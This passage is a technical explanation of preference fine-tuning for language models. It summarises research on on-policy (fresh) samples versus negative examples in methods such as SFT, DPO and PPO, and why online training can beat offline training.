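ETO introduces negative examples and fresh samples together. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by grouping training methods by whether they sample from the current policy and whether they reduce the probability of any responses.

| Source of responses | Only pushes responses up | Also pushes responses down |
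|---|---|---|
| Recorded | SFT on preferred responses | DPO, IPO |
| Current policy | Repeated SFT on the best of several samples | PPO, REINFORCE |

The 10% example showed that either change can help by itself. One round of SFT reached 19%, while repeated SFT on fresh pairs and a contrastive loss on recorded pairs each got well above that.

Tajwar and colleagues measured the effect of freshness by varying how many responses they sampled before updating the policy, while keeping the training method the same. With a larger batch, more of the updates use responses from an out-of-date version of the policy. In one task, the reward favoured short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote. Fresher samples led to shorter responses with PPO and to higher rewards with two other methods, one of which never trains the policy to make a response less likely. In a second task, the reward favoured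 responses close to the dataset's average length of 203, and freshness made almost no difference.

The advantage was larger when the researchers skewed the preference data so that 95% of the responses came from a distribution with much shorter lengths than the starting model's. Fresher samples also gave higher rewards when the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on general instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training.

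Training can also use the same samples for several updates, which makes the data only partly fresh. PPO did about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, because it limits the influence of responses that have become unlikely under the current policy. SFT on the best samples improved with two updates per sample, but reusing samples too often made it worse by keeping the policy close to its older behaviour.

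Tajwar and colleagues tested negative examples on a simple artificial problem, using only a fixed set of recorded responses. They compared SFT on the best responses with a version that also lowered the probability of the worse ones, and the second version improved faster. They conclude that negative examples and fresh samples have complementary benefits, and that both matter most when good responses are unlikely under the starting model. When the starting model already gives good responses a high probability, offline imitation can be enough.

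The later *GroupDPO* results on mathematics, where DPO with an imitation term beat RFT, point the same way about negatives.

#### Why fresh samples help without fresh judgements

Tajwar and colleagues' language-model experiments used a reward model, not annotators, to score the new responses. The reward model was trained on the same comparisons that an offline method would use. Swamy and colleagues consider why scoring new responses this way should help, since sampling from a policy can't create new information about what people prefer.

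Under ideal conditions, learning a reward and then applying reinforcement learning provably has no advantage over offline training. Offline training searches for the policy whose summed log-probabilities best explain the comparisons, while the reward-based route first searches for the reward that best explains them. If the reward model can represent exactly the same scores as the policy's log-probabilities, the two searches have the same solution. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness then turns that reward back into the same policy. A similar result holds for DPO with a reference policy, provided the policies can represent the solution. The equivalence doesn't depend on the number of comparisons or how much behaviour they cover.

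In practice, online methods usually do better than offline ones, so some condition must fail. Swamy and colleagues studied this with language models that summarise posts, using DPO for both the offline and online versions. Both versions therefore learn from rejected responses, so a difference in the loss can't explain the gap. They found evidence that none of three explanations fully accounts for it: that online training keeps the policy closer to its starting point, that sampling makes the optimisation easier, and that reward models can learn from a wider range of data.

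The explanation that held up best is that judging a response is often simpler than producing one. In the task where shorter responses are better, a reward model can learn the rule from a few comparisons because it only has to measure length. A policy has to change its decisions at many points in many different responses, and a limited set of pairs may not be enough for it to learn how. Once the reward model has learned the rule, the policy can generate responses that aren't in the dataset and learn from their scores. If this explanation is right, fresh samples should help much less when judging a response is as hard as writing it.

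ETO had a further advantage because the environment scored each new attempt by its outcome. Those scores could expose mistakes that a reward model fitted to old comparisons would miss. A chatbot developer with only old comparisons can still easily generate and score new responses, because the result of appending a token is certain. For a robot, the developer also needs to know where each new action leads, which requires a simulator, a learned model of the environment or the robot itself.
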